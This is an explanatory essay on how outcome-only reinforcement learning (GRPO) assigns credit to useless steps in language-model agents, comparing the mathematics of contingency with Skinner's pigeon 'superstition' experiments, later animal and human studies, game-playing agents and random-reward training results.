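The calculation is the same whether the search comes at step 3 or step 180. Length matters indirectly, because the more decisions a result depends on, the less each is likely to contribute. Wei and colleagues' smallest command-line runs had 200 updates of 128 attempts each, 25,600 in total, spread over many different tasks. Small pushes in the right direction add up even without statistical significance, but in the meantime useless steps can look as good as useful ones. After 400 attempts the standard error is still five percentage points, so more than 80% of the time, a step with no effect will appear to help or hurt by over one point.

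### One bit per attempt

In information theory, a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, so no method can learn more than that from the result alone. It carries the full bit only if a pass and a failure were equally likely. If one attempt in eight passes, each result carries 0.54 bits on average, and if one in a hundred passes, 0.08 bits.

Identifying one decisive step among 200 takes $\log_2 200$, about 7.6 bits, so it would take at least eight attempts even if each were a perfectly designed test. Real attempts are much worse tests because they differ in many ways at once. The ceiling of one bit per attempt is the same for a 1,000-token answer to a mathematics question as for a 131,000-token software task. The transcript of the longer attempt contains far more information, such as error messages and test results along the way, but GRPO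 does not use it to assign credit.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared this kind of training to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a learner does a long stretch of work, gets one number at the end, and applies it to everything it did, including the wrong turns. He argued that a person would review the work and decide which parts had gone well. He is right about any single attempt, but over many attempts, a wrong turn that lowers the chance of success will appear more often in the failures. GRPO will therefore make that wrong turn less likely, though it won't correct a harmless detour in this way.

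In the 2026 surveys, Zhang also points out that a single wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it, and Chen and colleagues write that uniform credit systematically blames and rewards steps that did not cause the result. Researchers have proposed many ways to credit steps separately, but Zhang found that they had tested them on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. Zhang suspects that at those lengths, estimating credit turn by turn may require too much computation and become unreliable. The critic results also suggest that these estimates become unreliable, since the critics were already close to guessing at the far end of attempts on ALFWorld and WebShop, which Zhang says typically last only 5 to 20 turns.

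### What carries over from animals

In GRPO, as in animals, useful acts are harder to single out when the reward comes at the end of a long series of events. The cause resembles Revusky's interference more than a simple delay gradient, because the number of competing events matters and the number of seconds does not. But in rats the interference comes mainly from events between the choice and the food, whereas in GRPO the hundred steps before the repair obscure its effect as much as the hundred steps after it.

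Outcome-only training does not share animal learning's bias toward acts just before the reward, unless developers reintroduce it with a discount or an imperfect critic. If agents trained with basic GRPO add useless steps mainly at the end of their work, something else must be the cause, perhaps tendencies they had before this training.

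## Coincidence and contingency

Even without a delay gradient, outcome-only training can seem bound to produce superstitious behaviour. The argument is short:

1. Training strengthens every step of a successful attempt.
2. Successful attempts contain useless steps.
3. Therefore, training strengthens useless steps.

*Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of reasoning as the prevailing explanation for why trained agents repeat unproductive actions.

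In GRPO, an attempt that passes by luck gets the same positive advantage as one that passes through sound reasoning. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) gives formulas for the case where a response reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning. Suppose a grader marks four of eight responses correct, but one of the four used flawed reasoning. That response gets an advantage of +1, when it would have got −0.77 if the grader had detected the flaw and marked it wrong. The error also affects the other responses, since the three sound ones get +1 instead of +1.29 and the four wrong ones get −1 instead of −0.77.

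But the argument leaves out failed attempts. Useless steps occur in those too, and training then weakens them. Whether a useless step is strengthened overall depends on whether successes strengthen it more than failures weaken it, which can't be determined from the premises.

### One group of eight attempts

Suppose an agent tries a task eight times and passes four times. In four of the attempts, it rereads a file that it still has in view, which has no effect on the result. By chance, three of these attempts pass and one fails. Each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so rereading gets a net credit of 3 − 1 = +2. The attempts without rereading include one pass and three failures, for a net credit of −2. Weakening the alternative also makes rereading more likely, so based on this group alone, the agent is learning a superstition.

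The opposite split is just as likely, however. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight attempts contain the rereading. If rereading has nothing to do with success, all 70 are equally probable:

| Passes with rereading | Failures with rereading | Net credit for rereading | Share of such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +4 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1 | +2 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 22.9% |
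| 0 | 4 | −4 | 1.4% |

The net credit averages zero. Nearly a quarter of such groups strengthen rereading as much as the example does, and just as many weaken it by the same amount.

### The expected push

To derive the general result, suppose that at some point in a task the agent performs a certain behaviour with probability $q$, and that it then succeeds with probability $p_1$ if it performed the behaviour and $p_0$ if it did not. The derivation uses the log-odds of the behaviour, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, because a language model computes its probabilities from raw scores, and with two options the log-odds is the difference between their scores.

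A small increase in the log-odds raises the log-probability of the behaviour at a rate of $1-q$ and lowers the log-probability of its absence at a rate of $q$. The training update multiplies these rates by the attempt's advantage. If the baseline is $b$, the advantage averages $p_1 - b$ with the behaviour and $p_0 - b$ without it. The expected push on the log-odds is therefore

$$q(1-q)(p_1 - b) - (1-q)\,q\,(p_0 - b) = q(1-q)(p_1 - p_0)$$

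The last factor is $\Delta P$, the psychologists' measure of contingency. A neutral act has $p_1 = p_0$, so it gets no push on average. If writing a summary file uses up turns and lowers the chance of success from 50% to 48%, and the agent writes the file half the time, the expected push is $0.25 \times (-0.02) = -0.005$, so training slowly discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the push for a useful or harmful act, but the average push for a neutral act stays at zero because whether the act occurs is unrelated to any of the rewards in the group.

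Because of the factor $q(1-q)$, a harmful habit that the agent shows 99% of the time gets a corrective push about 25 times weaker than one it shows half the time. Writing needless summaries gets an average push of zero, so training does not, on average, remove the habit from an agent that already had it.

The result does not depend on the baseline $b$, so the superstition argument would fail even if training never weakened any behavior directly. Suppose training strengthened whatever the agent did in passing attempts and ignored failed ones. Passing attempts without the summary file would then strengthen stopping without one. Because the probabilities of writing and not writing a summary must add up to one, this would make the summary less likely by exactly as much, on average, as passing attempts with a summary made it more likely.

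The same cancellation applies when an agent is already in a good position before it takes a pointless step. Suppose an agent that has found the bug passes 90% of the time and writes a summary half the time, while an agent that is still lost never writes one. Summaries are then correlated with success across the finished attempts, and the average summary gets a positive advantage. But once the agent has found the bug, stopping without a summary gets the same positive advantage. Whether training favours the summary depends on the difference between these two continuations of the same text. Since the model chooses between them by a random draw, each decision works like a small randomised experiment.

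Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derive an equivalent result for sound and flawed reasoning. Liu, Wu and colleagues prove a matching lemma for flawed actions by agents. In Wen and colleagues' version, sound reasoning occurs with probability $p_c$ and leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, while flawed reasoning leads to it with probability $\beta$. In large groups, the expected advantage is $(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$ for sound reasoning and $-p_c(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$ for flawed reasoning, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the responses reason soundly, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.3$, then flawed reasoning is rewarded three times in ten, but its average advantage is about −0.5.

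To test this, Wen and colleagues had a second language model judge the reasoning of a mathematics model before and after training that rewarded only right answers. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of $K$ responses had both sound reasoning and the right answer. The model solved more problems after training for every $K$ they tried, up to 1,024.

A more direct test separates the amount of reward from what the reward is correlated with. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering or answer immediately. They trained the models in the immediate mode and rewarded only correct final answers, yet the responses grew longer and used phrases like "wait" and "let me check" more often. In the largest model, such phrases rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per response. Before this training,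 when the model answered the same question several times, its correct answers tended to resemble its long reasoning slightly more than its wrong answers did.

The researchers then took single training steps from the original model and measured how far each moved its internal activity towards the long-reasoning mode, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the modes:

| How the step weighted the responses | Movement towards long reasoning |
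|---|---|
| Normal GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
| Only the positive advantages (correct answers) | +0.0072 |
| Only the negative advantages (wrong answers) | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled at random within each group | −0.0022 |
| Every response strengthened equally | +0.0006 |

Shuffling the credit within each group kept the amounts of positive and negative credit the same but broke their connection with correctness, and the shift towards long reasoning disappeared. Strengthening only the correct answers worked almost as well as the full method, as expected from the algebra. These results show that a behaviour nobody asked for becomes more common when it accompanies success, and that strengthening every response in a batch does little to increase it. They aren't an example of a useless habit, because long reasoning helps these models.

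### Contingency in animals

Psychologists test the role of contingency by giving animals rewards that don't depend on what they do. Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, set the chance of reward separately for moments when a rat pressed a lever and moments when it did not. When free rewards made the two chances equal, the rats pressed less. A press still brought a reward as often as before, so the drop was not extinction, the decline of a behaviour after its reward stops. If the strength of the behaviour depended only on how often reward closely followed a press, the rats should have kept pressing at the same rate.

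Free food might reduce pressing simply because the animals are full or busy eating. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, a study of decision-making in rats, controlled for this. The rats earned grain pellets with one lever and chocolate pellets with another, in separate sessions. Each second with a press had a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet, and each second without a press had the same chance of bringing a free pellet, which was always of one flavour. For that flavour's lever, the contingency was 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Rats also received free food in sessions with the other lever, but pressing it was still the only way to get its flavour. In experiments of this type, rats usually cut back mainly on the action that earns the same pellet they get free.

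A defender of contiguity could reasonably reply that free pellets arrive while the rat is sniffing or grooming, so they strengthen those behaviors, which compete with pressing. The rat could then behave as if it had calculated $\Delta P$ without doing so, much as a training program that only strengthens passing attempts ends up following the contingency. Hammond's result rules out the idea that pressing gains from its own rewards regardless of what else the rewards follow, but it doesn't show how the rat comes to follow the contingency.

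Comparing delayed food with free food is a harder test of contiguity as an explanation, since in both cases food need not come right after a response. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) reviews several such comparisons. Catania and Keller (1981) found that pigeons pecked faster when food depended on pecking than when it came regardless, even after the experimenters had put delays between the pecks and the food. Appel and Hiss (1962) gave the same pigeons periods of dependent food and periods of free food. Pecking stayed high when food depended on it and declined when food was free, but some pecking persisted, so the birds were imperfectly sensitive to the contingency.

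In 1978, the psychologist Peter Killeen proposed an explanation for why an animal that can detect a contingency would act as though a false one were real. He had run an experiment in which pigeons in effect reported whether they had caused something. A lit key went dark, sometimes because the pigeon had pecked it and sometimes on its own. The pigeon then earned food by pecking one side key if it had caused the change and another if it had not. The pigeons were right in 80 to 90% of trials. They were more likely to report causing the change when they had pecked just before it, and they leaned towards whichever answer earned more food.

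Killeen concluded that superstition comes from bias rather than a failure to detect causes. If missing a real source of food is 19 times as bad as wasting a peck, a pigeon does best to act as if its pecks work whenever the chance that they do exceeds 5%, even if that makes it wrong most of the time.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six pigeons and added two other consequences, three seconds of food and three seconds of darkness. The birds again did well when a key went dark. They did worse after the longer darkness and were close to chance after food, even with extra training. This weakens Killeen's case, because most experiments on superstition use food as the consequence. But the pigeons showed no general tendency to indicate that they had caused the food, as they would if they credited themselves with every coincidence. Their main bias was towards the right-hand key,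 perhaps because of where the perches stood. Eating may also have reduced their accuracy by disrupting their memory or making them turn away from the key they were about to choose.

Killeen later attributed superstition to insufficient data or prior beliefs, according to ASU News' *'Very superstitious'*. Both have rough counterparts in a language model, which trains on a limited number of attempts and starts with habits from earlier training. GRPO has no counterpart to the lopsided payoff, because its update doesn't compare the harm of a wasted step with the harm of missing a real cause.

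### Where the zero can fail

The result for neutral acts is an average over many attempts, and a real training run has a limited number of them. In the groups of eight above, the net credit for rereading has a standard deviation of about 1.5. After 100 such groups, the average will usually be within about 0.15 of zero, but the total will typically be about 15 above or below zero. A total of 15 is as much credit as seven or eight groups would give if they all had the lucky three-to-one split. Nothing in the update pulls the total back toward zero. This random movement is called drift, and it can leave an agent with a habit that never had any effect on reward. A habit that has drifted close to certainty will also be slow to drift away again.

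The derivation also assumes that training can adjust the log-odds of one act without affecting others. In a neural network the same parameters serve many acts, so strengthening a useful act can strengthen others too. Liu, Wu and colleagues attribute the persistence of flawed actions to this kind of leakage between similar acts. Zhu and colleagues found an odd example in a Qwen3 model, which writes a special marker to close its reasoning when it reasons at length. In the quick mode there is no reasoning to close, and the original model never wrote the marker in 1,260 responses. The researchers then scaled up the whole change that training had made to the model's parameters. When they multiplied the change by 1.5, the marker appeared in 6% of responses, and when they tripled it, the marker appeared in 51%, nearly always close to where the long-reasoning mode would have put it. The reward had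 never depended on the marker. These exaggerated models are far from anything that training produced, but they show that training was moving the parameters in a direction that, taken further, produces the marker.

Finally, the update has to be unbiased, meaning that its average must match the formula. Discounting, inaccurate critics and clipping can all bias it, and such biases may help explain why training on random rewards sometimes changes a model systematically. AdamW, the optimiser that Zhu and colleagues used, can also bias the update because it rescales each parameter's updates according to their recent size, so updates that cancel before the rescaling may not cancel after it.

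The effect is easy to calculate for the original GRPO, which divides by length. Suppose an agent is searching the wrong half of a program and has a 10% chance of passing, in a group where half the attempts pass. Its expected advantage is (0.1 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.8, whether or not it rereads some files. But rereading lengthens the attempt from 100,000 to 110,000 tokens, which makes each token's share of the penalty about 9% smaller. Training therefore favors rereading, as strongly as if it had raised the chance of success by nearly four percentage points. When the agent's expected advantage is positive, the bias reverses.

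### Rituals that come to work

A useless act can also stop being useless, because the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_0$ depend on what the agent does afterwards, and training changes that too.

Suppose an agent sometimes writes a plan file before it edits any code, and at first it passes 60% of the time with or without a plan. Drift, or a habit from earlier training, then leads it to write a plan in 90% of attempts. The agent now practises its later steps almost entirely with a plan in view, and those steps may come to depend on it. For instance, the agent may take the list of files to edit from the plan instead of working it out from the code. Eventually it passes 75% of the time with a plan and still only 60% without. The expected push is now $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.0135$ in favour of the plan, so training sustains a habit that began by accident. At this stage the plan really does raise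 the chance of success, so training is no longer crediting a coincidence, but the plan helps only because of how this agent has learned to work.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies the underlying dependence in a much simpler setting. An agent in a corridor must fetch a key from one end and then open a door at the other. It always starts near the key, so it has the key by the time it approaches the door. It can therefore learn to act on its position and ignore whether it is carrying the key. An agent that has learned this tries to open the door without the key if the experimenter starts it next to the door. Suau calls this policy confounding because the agent's own policy creates the correlation that its later choices rely on.

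In Suau's three small test environments, agents trained on raw returns failed when they started off their usual path, while agents trained on advantages (returns minus a baseline) coped. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, but with limited samples it reduces the weight of common situations relative to rare ones, so the agent learns more from the cases in which its shortcut fails. GRPO probably offers less of this protection because its baseline is a single average for the whole task, whereas Suau's is the expected return from the agent's current situation.

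Animals develop similar dependencies. In an experiment by Peter Urcuioli that Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe, pigeons saw a sample and later had to choose the key that matched it. They behaved differently towards different samples, and their later choice depended on that behaviour, not on the sample. When the experimenter disrupted the behaviour, the pigeons matched less accurately.

Developers could test whether a habit like writing the plan file is a ritual by having a different model finish the task with and without the plan. If the second model does equally well either way, the first agent's need for the plan comes from its own habits. Restoring the first agent to an earlier state and comparing its own pass rates with and without the plan would not expose the ritual, because that agent does worse without it. Developers could also block the plan file and continue training to see whether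 the pass rate recovers. Until the agent has practiced working without the plan, it will do worse wherever it can't write one, for example on a system where it has no permission to create files.

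## Superstitious behaviour in pigeons, people and game-playing agents

The idea that chance rewards create useless habits comes largely from Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock brought a food hopper within reach every 15 seconds, for five seconds at a time, regardless of what the bird was doing.

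Six of the eight birds nevertheless developed a habit so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on how often it occurred. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body from side to side, and one made brushing movements towards the floor. None of these acts had been noticeable before the regular feeding began.

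Skinner attributed the habits to accidental reinforcement. A bird happened to be doing something when food arrived, so it did that more often and was more likely to be doing it when food next arrived. He expected short intervals between feedings to produce habits most effectively. Two seconds after eating, a pigeon is nearly always close to the hopper, so it tends to be doing much the same thing each time food arrives, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere. A longer wait also leaves time for more unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the habit.

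One bird, fed once a minute, began by turning its head sharply to the left, and over many hours this grew into a hop from one foot to the other. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he resumed the feeding. He then withheld food until the hopping faded again, but when he restarted the feeding, the bird walked around the cage instead and never went back to hopping. Skinner compared such habits to a bowler twisting his arm after releasing the ball.

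### What later observers saw

Steele (2019) points out in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that Skinner did not report how many sessions he ran or how close to the food each act came. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, while an observer recorded what each bird did from second to second. Over dozens of sessions, the behaviour settled into two classes that differed in timing. *Interim* activities came soon after a feeding, when no more food was due. They included turning, wing-flapping and pecking at the floor, and varied from bird to bird. The *terminal* response began later in the interval and usually continued until the food arrived. In all four birds, it eventually became pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

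Skinner's explanation does not easily account for how this pecking developed. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so they were most often doing this when food came. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened the behaviour, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in the earlier ones.

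The birds' pecking also closely followed the chance of food. The irregular schedule happened to contain no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds long, and two birds pecked slightly less during that gap. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that most of the birds had come to peck when food was due because pigeons peck at food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for it. They linked this to instinctive drift, in which an animal's natural feeding behaviour disrupts a trick it has learned.

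Timberlake and Lucas (1985) reported nine experiments in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, most of which gave four pigeons food every 15 seconds. Their birds also behaved much like one another, but few of them pecked. A typical bird walked away from the feeder after eating, came back, and then stepped from side to side along the feeder wall, bumping it with its breast, swinging its neck and bobbing its head. Several of Skinner's separate rituals look like parts of this routine.

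Several of the experiments tested the accident explanation directly:

- Two birds first earned food by pecking the wall and two by turning in circles, which should have given those acts a head start in any accidental pairing with free food. Both acts declined when the food became free, and the usual routine emerged, although the birds trained to turn walked about more than the others.
- Four birds went through 12 sessions without food, as in Skinner's test with the hopping bird. When the food returned, they resumed the same routine instead of picking up a new one.
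- Four birds lost their next feeding if they had been close to the feeder. All of them developed the wall routine anyway, and one kept it up at its own expense. The others did it less over time and mostly stood to one side or circled, which birds on free food also do.
- When the feeder was in the middle of the floor, two of the four birds mostly walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search the ground for grain.

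Timberlake and Lucas also had the impression that their birds' behaviour varied most at the start and then became more alike. If accidental reinforcement had been shaping the behaviour, it should have differed more from bird to bird over time.

### What survives of Skinner's account

Skinner stood by his account in *Upon Further Reflection*, in a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, saying that he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. He may have been watching a different stage of learning from the researchers who tried to replicate his work. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, argues that the supposed replications focused on settled behaviour and so may not have repeated Skinner's experiment. Timberlake and Lucas accept that Skinner probably made most of his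 observations early, when differences between birds may be more obvious, but they had no strong evidence that such differences last.

Better support for Skinner comes from acts that once earned food. In *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) first gave three pigeons free food every 15 seconds, and all three developed the wall routine. The researchers then rewarded the birds for raising their heads into an invisible sphere, three centimetres wide, near the back of the chamber, which none of them had done before. When the food became free again, the birds still tended to head towards the sphere just after eating, then return to the feeder wall before the next meal. Two of them did this reliably, even after 20 or more sessions of free food. The earlier training still affected what the birds did early in the interval,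 but they performed the wall routine in the last seconds before food, when accidental reinforcement should be strongest.

Other research shows less persistence. Appel and Hiss's pigeons pecked less once food no longer depended on pecking, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, report that pecking in such experiments often falls almost to zero. When pigeons kept pecking, the experimenters had often used coloured or flashing lights, and a light that regularly comes before food can provoke pecking by itself. The review also covers therapists who give people rewards on a timer to reduce problem behaviour. The evidence suggests that these clients rarely pick up odd rituals or keep the old behaviour going, and only briefly when they do, whereas Skinner's account predicts that this should happen often.

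Skinner was right that free food at regular times produces repetitive behaviour that does nothing to bring the food, but he was probably wrong about where most of that behaviour comes from. Accidental pairings of an act with food may change the details of the behaviour or help preserve an act that reward has already established, but there is little evidence that they can turn an arbitrary movement into a ritual.

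### People and chance rewards

In 1987, Koichi Ono gave 20 students three levers to pull while rewards came on a timer, regardless of what the students did. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

Useless acts seem to be more common when they are mixed with useful ones. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons. Presses on one were rewarded at unpredictable times, 30 seconds apart on average, and presses on the other were never rewarded. Most people pressed both. Someone who pressed the useless button and then the working one would often be rewarded a moment later, so the reward closely followed both presses. Catania and Cutts then added a *changeover delay*, which kept the working button from producing a reward until some time after the person had stopped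 pressing the useless one. This reduced or eliminated the useless presses, although some others who had the delay from the start still developed complex rituals.

The result fits the contiguity view, since the delay separated the useless press from the reward. But the delay also changed the contingency, because every detour to the useless button now postponed the next payment, whereas without the delay a detour had almost no downside. Only this postponement would discourage the useless act in an agent trained with GRPO.

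People's sense of control also depends on how often they succeed. In Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024), *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*, 281 people played a 100-round game in which they typed sequences on four keys to find gems. The rewards were random, with average rates from 10% to 90% depending on the group. People felt more in control when rewards were more frequent, but the effect levelled off at a rate of about 50%. They tended to repeat a sequence that had just won, and with frequent rewards they tried a smaller variety of sequences. Someone who keeps repeating a winning sequence has few chances to discover that others would win just as often.

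GRPO avoids this tilt towards success by subtracting the group's average score. An action with no effect therefore gets as much chance credit and blame when 10% of attempts pass as when 90% do. At either rate, about 43% of groups of eight attempts would have identical scores and provide no training signal, compared with fewer than 1% at a 50% pass rate. A useless habit can therefore drift most on tasks of medium difficulty.

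People's ratings of their own control are weaker evidence of superstition than their behaviour is. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which people tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen. Those who saw it rarely or never were especially confident that they had found a method, though nothing they did had any effect. Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that people can invent rules from instructions and a few coincidences, so their answers may be poor evidence of how reward directly affects behaviour. People can also judge real contingencies well. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which students tapped a telegraph key and rated how far the taps caused an outcome. Their ratings roughly matched the true probability.

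### Useless acts that help with waiting

Some apparently superstitious acts do raise the chance of reward. In 1961, Alfred Bruner and Samuel Revusky gave four high-school students four telegraph keys each. Only one key earned money, and only if the student pressed it during a short window that opened about eight seconds after their last press of that key. In between, the students began pressing the other keys in regular patterns. They believed that these presses helped earn the money.

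The students were wrong about the cause, because the equipment ignored the extra presses. But the pattern filled the required delay, so a student who went through it at a steady pace would return to the working key at about the right moment. The extra presses were therefore collateral rather than incidental behaviour, because without them the student would press at the wrong time more often and earn less.

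Animals do similar things when they have to space their responses. Pigeons, for example, pace or turn in circles. In 1965, Victor Laties and colleagues described a rat that nibbled its tail between lever presses. When they discouraged the nibbling, partly by painting the tail with a bitter substance, the rat pressed too early more often and earned less food. In later work by the same group, rats gnawed on wood while they waited, and their timing got worse when the researchers took the wood away.

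These acts might help the rat time its presses, with the end of the nibbling serving as a cue to press, or they might just keep it busy and away from the lever. Holding back seems difficult in itself. *Marc Richelle (1930–2021) and the Study of Temporal Regulation of Behaviour* describes cats that often paused for as long as five minutes after a reward when pausing was optional, yet could not space their responses by more than a minute or two when their food depended on it.

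However, animals that act in a regular sequence do not always use the sequence to keep time. Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons went through their interim and terminal behaviour in a rigid order, but the later a bird began an act, the less time it spent on it. If each act had been the cue for the next, an act that started late should also have ended late. The birds evidently had some other way of keeping time and timed their acts by it.

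### The walk to the corner in Invest

The same ambiguity arose in an early experiment with game-playing programs. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained agents on small video games designed to mislead them. In one, called Invest, the player collects a few coins and can hand them to three bankers. A banker takes the coins, disappears, and returns later with a larger sum:

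| Banker | Takes | Pays back | Delay in game ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 |

The researchers trained five agents from different random starting points. At first the agents bumped into all the bankers by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate loss and gave up Blue first, then Red, then Green, from the longest delay to the shortest. Later they rediscovered Green. All five ended up with the same odd routine: they invested with Green, ran to the far right of the board, waited in the top or bottom corner until Green returned, and ran back to invest again. Standing next to Green would have let them reinvest sooner. The agents averaged about 70 points, while the best of six planning programs, which could simulate the game ahead of time, averaged 190.

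Bontrager and colleagues offer two explanations for the walk. They call it a superstition like those of Skinner's pigeons, in which an agent happened to wander off after investing, was in a certain spot when the money arrived, and kept going back there. They also note that reaching the corner took roughly as long as the payout took to arrive, which suggests that the agent used the walk to predict the reward.

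The clock explanation makes sense given how these agents learned. They used advantage actor-critic, in which the critic estimates value from the screen alone. The standard version shows the network only the last few frames, so an agent standing beside Green's empty place could not tell whether he had left two ticks ago or 28. If the agent always walks to the corner, its position shows how much time has passed. The critic can then learn that a payout is close when the agent nears the corner, and pass some of the payout's value back along the route to the original investment.

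The similarity of the five agents also favours the explanation that their habit works as a clock. If each agent had picked up its habit by accident, the waiting places would probably have been scattered across the board, just as accidental reinforcement should have made Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons differ. The agents used two different corners, but both were on the far side, where the walk was long. This evidence is still thin, because there were only five agents and an agent that runs in one direction on a small board will end up against a wall. The lost reward doesn't rule out superstition either, because training is slow to correct a habit that has become nearly constant.

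### Shared rewards in Roller Champions

A year later, developers at the games company Ubisoft changed their training to avoid superstition. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, trained computer players for a three-on-three skating game. When one player carried the ball past a checkpoint or scored, the whole team got the reward, and the other team could get a penalty. A player jumping on the spot at the far end of the arena was therefore rewarded for a goal it had not helped to score.

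To counter this, the developers enlarged the batch, the amount of play the program collects before each update. They did not measure the effect of this change alone. In principle it should help, because credit assigned by chance averages out over more play, and a batch four times as large halves the typical error in each update.

But the benefit depends on collecting more play overall. If the developers quadruple the batch without collecting more play, they make a quarter as many updates. With updates of the same average size, a useless act then drifts about a quarter as far, but useful acts also gain only a quarter as much. The ratio of drift to gain stays the same, although the smaller drift makes a useless habit less likely to become nearly certain early in training.

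Iskander and colleagues attribute more to *action masking*, which stops agents from choosing actions that are impossible at that moment, such as a move that has not yet recharged. Without masking, training was unstable, and when they used penalties, the agents eventually stopped acting. An impossible action does nothing, but it can still receive credit or blame for whatever happens next. Masking needs no extra data because it removes these actions from the agents' options.

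Both projects are now mainly of historical interest. Their agents were small networks that learned from scratch and received rewards throughout the game, and both methods relied on a critic. A language model trained only on outcomes starts with many more habits and gets much less feedback during a task.

### Removing the behaviour

An experimenter can test whether an act is superstitious or helps with timing by preventing it and seeing whether performance falls. Laties and colleagues did this with the tail-nibbling rat, and the test also works for less visible behaviour, such as the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Bontrager and colleagues don't report such a test for Invest, though it could have settled the question there. The experimenter would have to keep the agent near Green, because an agent barred only from the corner could make an equally long detour somewhere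 else.

The timing of the test matters too. The critic is needed only during training, so the walk may have helped the agent learn to invest and then become pointless. Once trained, the agent could see Green come back and would no longer need to know how long he had been away. Blocking the walk both in a finished agent and in a new one from the start of its training would separate the possibilities:

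| What the walk was | Walk blocked after training | Walk blocked throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| A superstition | Score stays the same or rises | Agent still learns to invest |
| An aid to learning, no longer needed | Score stays the same or rises | Agent does not learn to invest |
| A clock that the agent still uses | Score falls | Agent does not learn to invest, or finds another clock |

A fall in performance does not quite prove that the act kept time. A bitter-tasting tail might upset a rat, and an agent held in an unfamiliar place might perform worse just because the place is unfamiliar. A good control is to provide another way to keep time. If the walk served as a clock, agents trained with a visible countdown to Green's return should not need to walk, and should learn to wait beside him.

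The coding agent's rereading could be collateral behaviour in the same way. Suppose the agent has no command for waiting. It starts a test server that takes 20 seconds to get ready, then rereads three files before running the tests. It learns nothing new from the files. If the developers block the rereading, the tests run before the server is ready and the attempt fails. If they also add a 20-second pause, the attempt passes, which shows that the rereading helped only by filling the time.

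## Random reward and the habits a learner already has

Skinner fed his pigeons on a timer, regardless of what they were doing. The closest equivalent for a language model is to score each of its answers by a coin toss. Nobody would train a product this way, but the experiment is informative because useless acts, such as writing an unneeded summary file, are rewarded at random even in normal training.

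In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct grades raised it by 29.1 points. When the chance of reward was set to other values, from 70% down to 0.1%, accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

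Random reward also gradually raised the share of the model's answers that contained Python code, from 65% before training to as much as 95.6%. The model had no means of running the code, so it made up the output and carried on from there. This habit still helped. The model got 60.9% of its answers right when it used code and far fewer when it didn't, though the paper variously reports the lower figure as 28%, 29% and 35%. When the researchers made the untrained model start every answer by announcing that it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15 points, so the extra code probably explains part of the gain from random reward.

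Training with correct grades also made the model use code more often at first, but it then used code less often as it got better at reasoning in words. Random reward carries no information that could cause such a reversal.

Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random reward. The researchers found no code in the answers of the basic OLMo2-7B or the two Llama models they checked. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

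### How far chance alone can move a habit

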